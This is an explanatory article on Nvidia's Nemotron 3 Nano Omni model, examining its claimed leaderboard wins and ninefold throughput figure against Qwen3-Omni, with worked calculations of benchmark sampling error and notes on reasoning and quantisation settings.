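# Nemotron 3 Nano Omni: Benchmark Rankings and Serving Speed

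## What Nvidia announced and how to read its figures

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is an artificial intelligence model from Nvidia, the American maker of graphics processors (GPUs). It is called an omni model because it takes text, images, video and audio as input, though it answers only in text. Nvidia released it on 28 April 2026 as an open model, which means anyone may download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it under Nvidia's licence, including for commercial use. Nvidia's two main claims were that the model topped six leaderboards and that it reached nine times the throughput of other open omni models.

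### The release

According to Nvidia's model card, the page that accompanies the download, the model has 31 billion parameters (weights) and uses about 3 billion of them to process any one token. Nvidia's shorthand for this is 30B-A3B. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token because it has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router picks a few of the network's many parallel blocks. A vision encoder and an audio encoder convert pictures and sound into a form that the language model can process alongside text.

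*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), by Amala Sanjay Deshmukh, Kateryna Chumachenko, Tuomas Rintamaki and colleagues at Nvidia, describes the model as the first in its line to accept audio. Its predecessor, the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano V2 VL, handled text, images and video. The new model also doubles the context length, the maximum combined size of input and output, from 128K to 256K tokens. Nvidia's stated limits for single files are much tighter, at two minutes for a video and one hour for a sound recording. The model officially supports only English.

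Nvidia published three checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model. They differ in how many bits they spend on each weight:

| Checkpoint | Download size | Smallest GPU Nvidia lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62 GB | H100, 80 GB (data centre) |
| FP8 | 33 GB | L40S, 48 GB (data centre) |
| NVFP4 | 21 GB | RTX 5090, 32 GB (consumer) |

The model is no longer Nvidia's newest of this kind. Nvidia (2026) presented another multimodal model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 15 October.

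### Six leaderboards

In Nvidia's announcement the company described the model as "topping six leaderboards" for documents, video and audio, without naming them. Its Nemotron team did so in a guest post for the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. That post, vLLM's *Run Highly Efficient Multimodal Agentic AI with NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, lists these six:

| Leaderboard | What a model has to do | What Nvidia claims to lead in |
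|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | Answer questions about long documents that mix text with charts, tables and pictures | Accuracy |
| OCRBench v2 | Find, read and reason about text inside images, in English and Chinese | Accuracy |
| WorldSense | Answer 3,172 multiple-choice questions about 1,662 videos with sound | Accuracy |
| Daily-Omni | Answer 1,197 multiple-choice questions about short clips of daily life, using picture and sound together | Accuracy |
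| VoiceBench | Respond to spoken requests that test knowledge, instruction following and safety | Quality of answers |
| MediaPerf | Carry out production tasks, such as tagging, on real media footage | Speed and cost |

According to Nvidia, the model led five of the leaderboards on accuracy and one, MediaPerf (the last row), on efficiency. MediaPerf also assesses quality, but in its technical blog post on the release, Nvidia claimed only the highest throughput on every MediaPerf task and the lowest cost for tagging whole videos.

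Nvidia's claim about the five leaderboards also varies between its own texts. In the technical report, which includes full tables of scores, Deshmukh and colleagues wrote of "ranking at or near the top" of leaderboards "such as" those five. *Introducing Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, a short post on Nvidia's developer forum, uses the phrase "best-in-class" and lists only four, omitting OCRBench v2. Unlike "topping", "at or near the top" could mean second or third place.

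The wording also leaves unclear which models Nemotron is being compared with. A model can rank first among all models, among open models, or among open models of about its own size, and these are very different achievements. "Best-in-class" suggests one of the narrower comparisons but does not define the class. The vLLM post also claims "20% higher multimodal intelligence" than the best open alternative, but the figure can't be checked because the post names neither the benchmark nor the competing model.

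### Nine times the throughput, on one condition

In the headline of its announcement, Nvidia promised "up to 9x More Efficient AI Agents". The more exact claim behind it is "9x higher throughput than other open omni models with the same interactivity". Interactivity here is the speed at which each user receives output, and Nvidia held it equal when comparing the models.

The technical report's nine-times claim is narrower still. It is a per-GPU figure and compares Nemotron with only one model, Qwen3-Omni, an open 30B-A3B omni model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The report also says that Nemotron's lead over Qwen3-Omni is only about three times when the GPU serves one request at a time. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

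Not all news coverage kept Nvidia's condition about speed. The Decoder, a technology news site, included both the condition and the rival's name in its article *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model*. Verdict's *Nvidia debuts Nemotron 3 Nano Omni for multimodal AI efficiency* instead compared the model with open models "offering similar functionality". That wording replaces a speed requirement with a description of features, so readers can't tell what Nvidia held constant.

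In its forum post, Nvidia gives another figure, about three times higher throughput for video reasoning, but does not name the model it compares with. This does not necessarily contradict the ninefold figure. The technical report has two figures of about three, one from the one-request comparison with Qwen3-Omni and one from a comparison with Nemotron Nano V2 VL at equal interactivity. Nvidia could be referring to either in the forum post.

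### Tokens, speed and waiting

Language models process input as tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then reduces their number by a factor of four. A document page of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels starts as 6,144 squares and reaches the language model as 1,536 tokens. At that rate, the 256K context holds about 170 pages. Sound takes fewer tokens, at 12.5 per second, or 45,000 per hour.

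Video takes a lot of compute because every sampled frame is an image. The model reduces the compute in two ways. Frame merging, which Nvidia calls Conv3D, fuses every two frames into one set of tokens before the vision encoder. At run time, token dropping (Efficient Video Sampling, or EVS) discards tokens that barely change from the previous frames.

The model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole input, many tokens in parallel, and keeps intermediate results in memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all those before it. The first phase accounts for most of the *time to first token*, the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output, so a long video or document lengthens that wait. After that, the user notices how quickly the rest of the answer appears.

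*Single-stream speed* is this pace, in output tokens per second, when the GPU serves only one request. Commercial services seldom run that way. At each step of generating output, the GPU fetches weights from its memory and can apply them to many requests at once. Adding users therefore raises the total number of tokens it produces, but it also makes each step take longer, so each user waits more.

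As a made-up example, suppose a GPU generates 200 tokens per second for a single user, 100 each for 20 users, or 40 each for 100 users. Its *output throughput*, the output tokens per second that one GPU produces for all its users together, is then 200, 2,000 or 4,000. A company could quote any of these figures, because the throughput depends on how slow a stream users will accept.

An *interactivity target* removes that freedom. The tester fixes the speed that each user must get, loads the GPU with as many users as it can serve at that speed, and compares the totals. At a target of 100 tokens per second per user, the GPU in the example totals 2,000 tokens per second. A rival model that can serve only four users at that speed totals 400, so the first model leads five to one. At a target of 40, the rival might serve 50 users, for a total of 2,000 against the first model's 4,000. The lead shrinks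 to two to one, although neither model has changed.

So a ratio of this kind applies only to the target and workload used in the test. In its technical blog post, Nvidia qualified its figures with "up to" and gave about 9.2 times for video and 7.4 times for sets of documents. At equal interactivity, each user sees text appear at the same pace from both models, so nine times the throughput does not mean that anyone gets an answer nine times sooner. The operator gains because one GPU can serve about nine times as many users. If the GPU costs the same per hour, each output token costs about a ninth as much.

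### Number formats and reasoning

Two settings affect both speed and accuracy, and any comparison has to state them.

The first is the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so the model's 31 billion weights take up 62 GB. FP8 uses about half as many bits, and NVFP4 uses about a quarter as many for the weights it covers. Weights stored in fewer bits take less time to fetch and leave more of the GPU's memory free for users' requests, but the rounding can reduce accuracy.

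Each checkpoint's name describes only part of the file. In the NVFP4 checkpoint, Nvidia stores the routed experts in 4 bits, several other parts in 8 bits, and the vision and audio encoders in 16 bits. This averages about five bits per weight, so the file is a third the size of the BF16 version rather than a quarter. A score measured on one checkpoint may not hold for another, and Nvidia ran its nine-times test on the NVFP4 version.

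The second setting is reasoning, which makes the model write out its working before it answers. Nvidia ships the model with reasoning on, and a developer can turn it off for any request. Nvidia's recommended settings allow up to 16,384 tokens of working with reasoning on, and cap the whole output at 1,024 tokens with reasoning off. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait about five and a half minutes for the longest permitted working and about 20 seconds for the longest answer without reasoning.

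Throughput figures count reasoning tokens as well as the tokens in the final answer. Two models with equal throughput can therefore finish very different numbers of answers per hour if one uses more reasoning tokens per answer. Turning reasoning on raises the model's score by more than 11 points on MMLongBench-Doc but does not improve it on Daily-Omni, and Nvidia advises users to try video and audio tasks with reasoning both on and off.

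### How precise a score is

Many of the gaps between models on these leaderboards are a point or two wide, and a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. A different set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different score. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, the usual estimate of this sampling error, known as the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. The reasoning is the same as for repeated tosses of a weighted coin. One question with a chance *p* of success has a variance of p(1 − p), averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the square root turns the result back into the units of the score.

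A score of 75% on Daily-Omni's 1,197 questions has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,197), or about 1.25 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way, which would cover the model's underlying accuracy about 95% of the time, runs from 72.5% to 77.5%. WorldSense has more questions, so a score of 55% there has a standard error of only about 0.9 points.

Comparing two models takes more care because both scores are uncertain. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference on Daily-Omni would be 1.25 × √2, or about 1.8 points, and a gap would have to reach roughly 3.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. But both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so a smaller gap can be meaningful. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right contribute to the difference in scores. If those were one in five, the standard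 error of the difference would fall to about 1.3 points, and a gap of 2.6 points would be enough. Calculating this requires each model's answer to every question, which a table of overall scores does not include.

The formula leaves out some uncertainty. Daily-Omni draws its 1,197 questions from 684 videos, so a model that misreads one clip may lose two questions, and the true error is probably somewhat larger than calculated. Nvidia's recommended settings for reasoning also let the model choose its words partly at random, so its score can vary slightly between runs. VoiceBench needs separate treatment because its headline score averages nine component tests, and a large gain on one can lift the average while the model trails on several others.

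## Nvidia's own tests on documents

Nvidia claims that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni leads five leaderboards in accuracy. Among these, its widest margin over Qwen3-Omni is on MMLongBench-Doc, where it scored 57.5% and Qwen3-Omni scored 49.5%. Nvidia measured its own model's score, and probably Qwen3-Omni's too, so the scores depend on how it ran the test.

### Where the scores come from

Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, lists VLMEvalKit as the software used for the model's vision and audio tests. This open-source toolkit sends a benchmark's questions to a model in a standard form, then collects and grades the replies. vLLM runs the model. Anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat such a test. The maintainers of MMLongBench-Doc accept results from either VLMEvalKit or their own code, according to OpenIXCLab's *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard*.

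Even with a shared toolkit, the tester chooses many settings, such as the resolution of each page image and how long the model may reason. A laboratory knows which settings suit its own model but may run a rival's model on the defaults. If it copies the rival's published score instead, the two scores may come from different prompts and settings. These differences can change a score by a couple of points. Nvidia reports 73.6% on Daily-Omni for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, while *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, by the model's makers, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), reports 75.8%.

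Nvidia does not state which Qwen3-Omni scores it measured, but nine of the 14 in its table of vision tests match figures in Alibaba's report. Three of the nine belong to the Thinking version, which reasons before answering, and one to the Instruct version, which answers directly. The other five belong to the base model, an earlier stage that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Two of the nine match to the second decimal, so Nvidia almost certainly copied them.

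Where Alibaba published scores for several of these versions, Nvidia always reports the highest. The resulting column therefore mixes scores from different versions, which favours Qwen3-Omni.

Alibaba's report has no counterpart to the other five scores, including the one for MMLongBench-Doc. Nvidia probably measured them itself, though it could have taken them from elsewhere. Nemotron's three largest leads over Qwen3-Omni in the table are all on these five tests.

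### What MMLongBench-Doc asks

Ma, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*, built the benchmark from 135 PDF documents of seven kinds, including financial reports, academic papers and brochures. The average document has 47.5 pages, though half have 28 or fewer. Ten of the researchers wrote or revised the 1,082 questions. (The abstract of an earlier version, *MMLongBench-Doc*, has slightly lower counts of 130 documents and 1,062 questions.)

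The questions fall into three groups:

| Type | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single-page | 494 | Finding one page among many |
| Cross-page | 365 | Combining evidence from two or more pages |
| Unanswerable | 223 | Recognising that the document has no answer |

Suppose a company's 60-page annual report has a chart of staff numbers since 2010 on page 23 and a table of revenue on page 41. "How many people did the company employ in 2019?" is a single-page question. "What was the revenue per employee in 2019?" needs both pages. "How many people did the company employ in 2005?" has no answer in the report, so a model that gives a number is wrong.

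The model replies in its own words, a second language model (GPT-4o in the original tests) reduces the reply to a short answer, and fixed rules compare that with the reference answer. Reference answers average 2.8 words. Ma and colleagues calculate both accuracy and an F1 score, which is meant to balance the answerable and unanswerable questions. The public leaderboard uses accuracy, on which a model that called every question unanswerable would score 20.6%.

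The researchers also removed 94 questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document. They then compared GPT-4o's answers with the reference answers and corrected faulty annotations in 13.8% of the samples. When they checked one another's work, they agreed only moderately on what caused the discrepancies, so a few reference answers may still be debatable. Human experts scored 65.8% on a subset of 238 questions. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, scored 42.8% on the full set.

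Length is only part of the difficulty, because models also fail to read or interpret pages they don't have to find. When Ma and colleagues gave three models only the pages containing the evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 20 points but still reached only about 40%, and GPT-4o gained about 10 points.

### The eight-point lead

Nvidia's model scores 57.5% with reasoning on and 46.1% with it off, up from 38.0% and 32.1% for its predecessor, Nemotron Nano V2 VL.

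The sampling error is small enough to make the lead over Qwen3-Omni convincing too. With 1,082 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points:

√(0.575 × 0.425 / 1,082) ≈ 0.015

If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and the eight-point gap would be 3.7 times as large. Partial credit for some answers would only reduce this error. Grouping could increase it, as on Daily-Omni, because each document has about eight questions. If results within a document had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise by about 30%, to 2.8 points, and the gap would still be nearly three times as large.

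Chance is thus unlikely to explain the gap, but a difference in settings is harder to rule out. Nvidia labels its own scores "reasoning on" or "reasoning off" but leaves the label blank for Qwen3-Omni. If Qwen3-Omni's 49.5% came from the Thinking version, it is fair to compare it with Nvidia's 57.5% with reasoning on. If it came from the Instruct version, the comparable Nvidia score is 46.1% with reasoning off. Nvidia's model would then trail by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

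Reasoning may matter less for Alibaba's models, however. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers a related family that handles text, images and video but not sound. Its 235-billion-parameter model scored 57.0% on MMLongBench-Doc without reasoning and 56.2% with it. Nvidia's model scored slightly higher, at 57.5%, with about an eighth as many parameters. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 53.6% for the smaller Flash version of Alibaba's newer closed omni model.

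Qwen3-Omni may also have scored lower because the documents are long. At 1,536 tokens per page, a document of average length takes about 73,000 tokens, though Qwen3-Omni's exact count may differ. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-Omni on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens, while Nvidia extended its own training to sequences of 262,144. If this difference explains the gap, Nvidia's lead on long documents may not carry over to short ones.

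### A cap on reasoning

Nvidia's own experiment shows how much one setting can change a score. Nvidia first let the model use up to 16,384 tokens with no separate limit on reasoning. It then kept the overall limit but capped reasoning at about 13,000 tokens, plus a grace period of 1,024, which left about 2,000 for the answer.

| Benchmark | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 54.5 | 56.8 |
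| MathVista | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| CharXiv (reasoning questions) | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Video-MME | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| RefCOCO | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| DocVQA | 95.3 | 95.2 |

Nvidia suggests that the cap helps by stopping the model when it gets stuck repeating itself and by shortening needlessly long reasoning on simple problems. Without a cap, a model stuck in a loop can use up all its tokens without answering.

The gain on MMLongBench-Doc is about 25 questions. That alone could be chance, but four of the six benchmarks improved by more than two points, so a real effect is likely. Anyone who runs the model without the cap will probably get lower scores than Nvidia's. Neither score in the experiment matches the headline 57.5%, and Nvidia does not explain the remaining 0.7-point difference.

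If Qwen3-Omni also ran out of tokens before answering some questions, a cap might have raised its 49.5% score. Nvidia published no test of this.

### OCRBench v2 and its two languages

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in images into text that a computer can process. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tests much more than that. Its 10,000 questions, each about a single image, cover 23 tasks, including finding a word's position, turning a table into code, solving a printed mathematics problem and reading handwriting. For example, a question might show a shop receipt and ask for the date and total in a specified format.

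The benchmark uses six types of scoring because right-or-wrong marking doesn't suit all these tasks. If a model has to draw a box around a word, its score depends on how much that box overlaps the correct one. If it has to copy out a page, its score depends on how closely its text resembles the original. The coin-toss formula for sampling error therefore doesn't apply directly to the overall score.

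The English and Chinese scores are not comparable because they cover different sets of abilities. The English score is the plain average across eight abilities. The Chinese score averages only five of these, leaving out locating text, locating and reading it together, and calculation. In English, most models did badly on the two that involve locating text.

Nvidia's model scored 67.0% in English and 52.7% in Chinese with reasoning on, and slightly lower with it off. The predecessor's best scores were 62.0% and 44.2%. Nvidia gives no score in either language for Qwen3-Omni, the model's main rival, so its table can't be used to compare the two on this benchmark.

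The Chinese score is also hard to reconcile with a claim to top the whole leaderboard. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, two older and smaller open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B, reached 55.6% and 55.7% on the public Chinese questions. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni does not officially support Chinese, so its score is unsurprising, but the claim can only hold for English.

Fu and colleagues drew on 81 existing academic datasets for their public questions, and developers may have trained on some of the same material. So they also collected 1,500 new images and kept them private. In English, InternVL3-14B fell from 52.6% on the public set to 46.8% on the private one, while the closed model GPT-4o rose from 46.5% to 47.6%. The researchers attributed this pattern to closed models handling new material better. Nvidia can only have run the public questions itself, and a score on those may overstate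 how well an open model reads unfamiliar images.

### Other image and document tests

Nvidia's remaining scores show where the model is strong and how much it depends on reasoning. The last column lists the Qwen3-Omni version with the same score in Alibaba's report.

| Benchmark | Task | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Qwen3-Omni | Matching version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | Reason about charts from scientific papers | 63.6 | 49.1 | 61.1 | None |
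| OCR-Reasoning | Solve problems in text-heavy images | 54.1 | 22.2 | 49.9 | None |
| DocVQA | Answer questions about single document pages | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | Base |
| InfoVQA | Answer questions about infographics | 86.8 | 83.6 | 83.3 | Base |
| ChartQA | Answer questions about charts | 90.3 | 89.9 | 89.5 | Thinking |
| TextVQA | Read text in photographs | 81.0 | 85.1 | 81.7 | Base |
| MathVista | Solve mathematics problems with pictures | 82.8 | 71.9 | 80.0 | Thinking |
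| MMMU | Answer university-level questions with images | 70.8 | 55.2 | 75.6 | Thinking |

With reasoning on, Nvidia's model leads on six of these eight tests, though by less than a point on DocVQA and ChartQA. With reasoning off, it trails on five. Reasoning helps most on tests that require working something out, such as OCR-Reasoning, but lowers the model's score by four points on TextVQA, which mainly requires reading.

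Nvidia's model trails Qwen3-Omni most clearly on MMMU, which tests subject knowledge as well as vision. Qwen3-Omni leads by 4.8 points with reasoning on for both models. Nvidia's model is therefore stronger on documents but not on images in general.

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni answers about 96% of questions correctly on DocVQA, where it has only one page to read, compared with 57.5% on MMLongBench-Doc. *SynthDocBench* (2026), a paper on another document benchmark, reports that across the field, too, the best results on MMLongBench-Doc are still far below those on single pages.

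The table in Nvidia's launch post, which the website traeai reposted, mixes scores obtained with reasoning on and off. It lists 65.8% for OCRBench v2 in English, with reasoning off, directly above 57.5% for MMLongBench-Doc, with reasoning on. A reader could easily assume that the whole column came from one setting. Nvidia did not always list the higher score, since the model reached 67.0% on OCRBench v2 with reasoning on.

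### Training on synthetic documents

Much of the progress on long documents probably comes from training data that Nvidia made for the purpose. *Training a VLM to Understand Long Documents*, by Mulepati, Rintamaki and two other Nvidia researchers, describes using other AI models to generate about 11.4 million question-answer pairs. The pairs contain about 45 billion tokens, including page images and written-out reasoning. That is roughly a tenth of the tokens in the model's supervised training, the phase in which it learns from worked examples.

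To train the model on the longest documents, Nvidia collected academic papers, financial reports and presentations. Vision-language models then wrote questions, answers and reasoning about single pages, groups of pages and whole documents. The final stage of supervised training used about 508,000 long visual examples, which averaged about 61,000 tokens, or roughly 40 pages. This is close to the average document length in MMLongBench-Doc.

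According to AI Productivity's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni Can Process 5+ Hours of Video, Audio*, the synthetic data improved long-document accuracy 2.19-fold. If the final score was 57.5%, the starting score was about 26%, only slightly more than a model would get by calling every question unanswerable. That would be well below the predecessor's 38.0%, so the baseline was probably an unfinished version of the new model rather than the predecessor. Some of the gain may therefore come from other changes, such as the longer context.

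Mulepati and colleagues also write that MMLongBench-Doc was their main evaluation target throughout the project. They used it to track progress and identify skills the model still lacked. This affects how the score should be interpreted, although nothing in Nvidia's account suggests that it trained the model on the test questions.

One is selection, since a team that repeatedly tests versions of a model on the same questions tends to keep versions that were partly lucky. Suppose it compared ten equally good versions, and for any two of them, one was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions. The highest-scoring version would score about 1.5 points too high on average. That is too little to explain an eight-point lead, let alone the 19.5-point gain over the predecessor.

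The other is specialisation, which could matter more. Developers can teach a model the particular skills that a benchmark rewards, such as declining unanswerable questions. In reinforcement learning, a later training phase that rewards good answers, Nvidia included about 4,000 unanswerable or mismatched prompts to teach the model to decline. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o handled 20% of the unanswerable questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 69%. A difference that large is worth about ten points of overall accuracy, more than Nvidia's whole lead over Qwen3-Omni. Nvidia does not break down its score by question type, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from declining unanswerable questions rather than finding answers.

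A company with many long reports to search may want exactly this specialisation. The improvement also seems to extend beyond the target benchmark. With reasoning on, the model beats its predecessor by 22 points on CharXiv and 20 on OCR-Reasoning, although some of that gain must come from the new underlying language model. The comparison with Qwen3-Omni is weaker evidence of general ability, because Nvidia optimised for this kind of test, whereas Alibaba did not include MMLongBench-Doc in its report on Qwen3-Omni. A fairer comparison would test both models on documents that neither company had seen, with the same limits on reasoning.

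## Nvidia's own tests on video and audio

Nvidia's model and Qwen3-Omni are much closer on video and audio than on long documents, where Nvidia's model won by eight points. Nvidia reports that its model leads by 1.4 points on WorldSense, 0.5 on Daily-Omni and 0.6 on VoiceBench. Nvidia ran its own model with the same software as in the document tests. Qwen3-Omni scores higher on some of the audio tests outside the six leaderboards.

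### WorldSense

*WorldSense* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,172 multiple-choice questions designed to require a model to combine picture and sound. The questions fall into 26 tasks, from recognising or counting sounds to working out causes. The 1,662 videos last 141 seconds on average and cover eight fields, including sport, games and music.

One question is about how the rhythm changes in a performance on the guzheng, a Chinese plucked string instrument. The correct option is from passionate to soothing, but models in the researchers' tests chose from soothing to intense. Neither subtitles nor a silent video would help with such a question.

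Eighty annotators wrote the questions after watching and listening to the videos. Reviewers sent back any that were unclear or that didn't need both picture and sound, and the team used AI models to find questions that were too easy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.4% from the picture alone, 34.6% from the sound alone and 48.0% with both, which suggests that the screening worked. Guessing would give about 25%.

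Nvidia's model scores 55.4% with reasoning on and 55.2% with it off. The Instruct version of Qwen3-Omni scores 54.0%, so the fairer comparison is with Nvidia's score without reasoning, which reduces the lead from 1.4 points to 1.2.

Both models score well below the best result that Hong and colleagues report, 65.1% for the closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Video-SALMONN 2+, an open model with 72 billion parameters, scored 56.5% in the same tests, slightly more than Nvidia's model.

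### Daily-Omni

*Daily-Omni* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on timing. It contains 1,197 multiple-choice questions about 684 video clips, each 30 or 60 seconds long. In one example, the model has to match particular speakers' voices with their gestures. In another, it has to compare the background sound in different parts of a clip.

The researchers also tested Qwen3-Omni. The scores of its Thinking version show which of the six tasks are hardest:

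| Task | What the model has to do | Qwen3-Omni Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Describe the circumstances around an event | 65.8 |
| Alignment | Say which sight and sound occurred together | 66.0 |
| Sequence | Put sights and sounds in order | 71.6 |
| Reasoning | Explain why something happened | 80.6 |
| Comparison | Compare two or more events | 80.9 |
| Inference | Work out something the clip doesn't state | 85.1 |

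AI models did most of the question writing. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the picture and sound of each clip separately, then matched events that happened at the same time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turned these notes into questions. The team then gave the questions, without the clips, to two other language models and discarded every question that both answered correctly, about 47% of the total.

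Finally, one person reviewed the remaining questions in less than 30 hours and kept about 30% of them. That implies roughly 4,000 questions at about 27 seconds each. This pace is possible because several questions shared each clip, but the reviewer may have missed some faulty ones.

A model needs both picture and sound to do well on this test. Qwen3-Omni's Thinking version scored 73.6% with picture and sound, 57.7% with picture only and 60.7% with sound only.

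Nvidia's model scores 74.1% with reasoning on, half a point more than the Thinking version of Qwen3-Omni. With reasoning off, it scores 74.5%, against 71.9% for the Instruct version. Nvidia's figures for Qwen3-Omni are the same as those in Zhou and colleagues' paper, so Nvidia probably took them from it.

Using a third party's measurements is reasonable, but it affects which model scores higher. Alibaba's own, higher score of 75.8% would put Qwen3-Omni 1.7 points ahead of Nvidia's model with reasoning on. The two published scores for Qwen3-Omni therefore differ by more than the two companies' models do in Nvidia's table.

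### Video-MME

Video-MME, which is not one of the six leaderboards, tests models on much longer videos. It has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, which average 17 minutes. A question might ask the order in which a cook adds ingredients in a 20-minute programme. Nvidia reports results for the test without subtitles.

Nvidia's model scores 72.2% with reasoning on and 70.8% with it off, up from 63.0% and 66.0% for its predecessor. Nvidia lists 70.5% for Qwen3-Omni, which is Alibaba's score for the Instruct version, which doesn't reason. The Thinking version scored 69.7%. Nvidia's lead is 2.5 points when both models reason, but only 0.3 points when neither does.

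These videos are far longer than the two minutes that Nvidia officially supports for a single file, and even the average WorldSense video is over the limit. The model can still process them because it samples frames. Nvidia used at most 256 frames per video during training, which is one frame every four seconds for a 17-minute video, so the model can miss anything brief.

### Which leads could be chance

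The leads are small, given that each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points on WorldSense and 1.3 on Daily-Omni. The 1.4-point lead on WorldSense amounts to about 44 of 3,172 questions, and the half-point lead on Daily-Omni amounts to six of 1,197.

The table below compares the models in the same mode. Nvidia does not publish the models' individual answers, so the last two columns assume that the models' errors are independent and that exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions.

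| Comparison | Nvidia's lead | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSense, no reasoning | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Daily-Omni, no reasoning | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Daily-Omni, reasoning | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Video-MME, no reasoning | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Video-MME, reasoning | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the lead on Video-MME with reasoning is at least twice its standard error under both assumptions, and it barely reaches that level under the first. The lead on Daily-Omni without reasoning just about reaches that level under the second assumption, but the other leads do not.

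Even the full 1.4-point gap on WorldSense would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 15% of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The actual share is probably higher, since each model misses nearly half the questions.

Zhou and colleagues also checked the stability of Daily-Omni scores by repeatedly drawing a random 80% of the videos. The scores of three models stayed within a range of 1.1 to 1.2 points. But these samples share most of their videos, so the test understates how much a score would change with entirely new videos.

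Together, these small leads are better evidence than any one of them alone. Without reasoning, Nvidia's model answers about 78 more of the three benchmarks' 7,069 questions correctly, a lead of 1.1 points. The standard error of that difference is 0.8 points if the two models' errors are independent, and 0.5 if exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions. Nvidia's model may be slightly better at video, but the scores don't establish it.

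Differences in settings matter as much as chance. In one experiment in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, Nvidia ran the BF16 checkpoint with frame merging but no token dropping, and averaged three runs. Going from 128 to 256 frames raised the Video-MME score from 68.7% to 70.7%, a larger change than the headline lead of 1.7 points over Qwen3-Omni. On WorldSense, the same runs scored 54.8% and 54.4%, compared with 55.2% in the main results. Both scores are less than a point above Qwen3-Omni's.

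The wording of the prompt may also affect the score. Hong and colleagues tried three prompts on an older model, VideoLLaMA2, and its WorldSense score ranged from 24.0% to 25.4%. That 1.4-point range is as large as Nvidia's lead, but VideoLLaMA2 did little better than guessing, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

### VoiceBench and its nine subtests

VoiceBench tests how well a model would work as a voice assistant. Real people speak some of the recorded requests, and text-to-speech software generates others. Many come from existing written benchmarks.

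Grading depends on the subtest. According to Voice AI Space, a website about voice technology, GPT-4 judges the open-ended answers. VoiceBench's leaderboard lists ratings out of five for three subtests, AlpacaEval, CommonEval and WildVoice, and multiplying these by 20 puts them on the same scale as the others. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen option with the correct one.

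Nvidia reports these scores, all with reasoning on. Its figures for Qwen3-Omni match Alibaba's for the Thinking version, so both models were using reasoning in this comparison.

| Subtest | What the model has to do | Nvidia's model | Qwen3-Omni | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions about the form of an answer | 88.7 | 80.6 | +8.1 |
| AdvBench | Refuse harmful requests | 100.0 | 97.2 | +2.8 |
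| BBH | Solve reasoning problems | 91.1 | 88.9 | +2.2 |
| WildVoice | Respond to open-ended requests | 91.7 | 90.5 | +1.2 |
| CommonEval | Respond to people with varied accents | 91.3 | 90.5 | +0.8 |
| MMSU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 12 subjects | 82.3 | 83.0 | −0.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 93.0 | 94.3 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaEval | Respond to open-ended requests | 95.0 | 96.4 | −1.4 |
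| SD-QA | Answer factual questions in different accents | 71.4 | 78.1 | −6.7 |
| **Average** | | **89.4** | **88.8** | **+0.6** |

The two largest differences are on IFEval, where Nvidia's model is clearly better, and SD-QA, where it is clearly worse. An IFEval request might be "Describe Paris in exactly three sentences, without using a comma." An SD-QA request might be "Which river runs through Vienna?", spoken with an Australian accent.

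The overall score is the average of nine equally weighted subtests. Nvidia's model gains a total of 15.1 points on the five subtests it wins and loses 10.1 on the other four. The net gain of 5.0 points, divided by nine, gives its overall lead of 0.6. IFEval alone contributes 0.9 points to the average, more than the whole lead. Without IFEval, Qwen3-Omni leads by 89.9 to 89.5.

Other ways of averaging the same scores give different results:

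| Method | Nvidia's model | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| All nine subtests equally | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Without IFEval | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| SD-QA counted twice | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| The three knowledge subtests only | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Five abilities equally | 90.9 | 88.9 |

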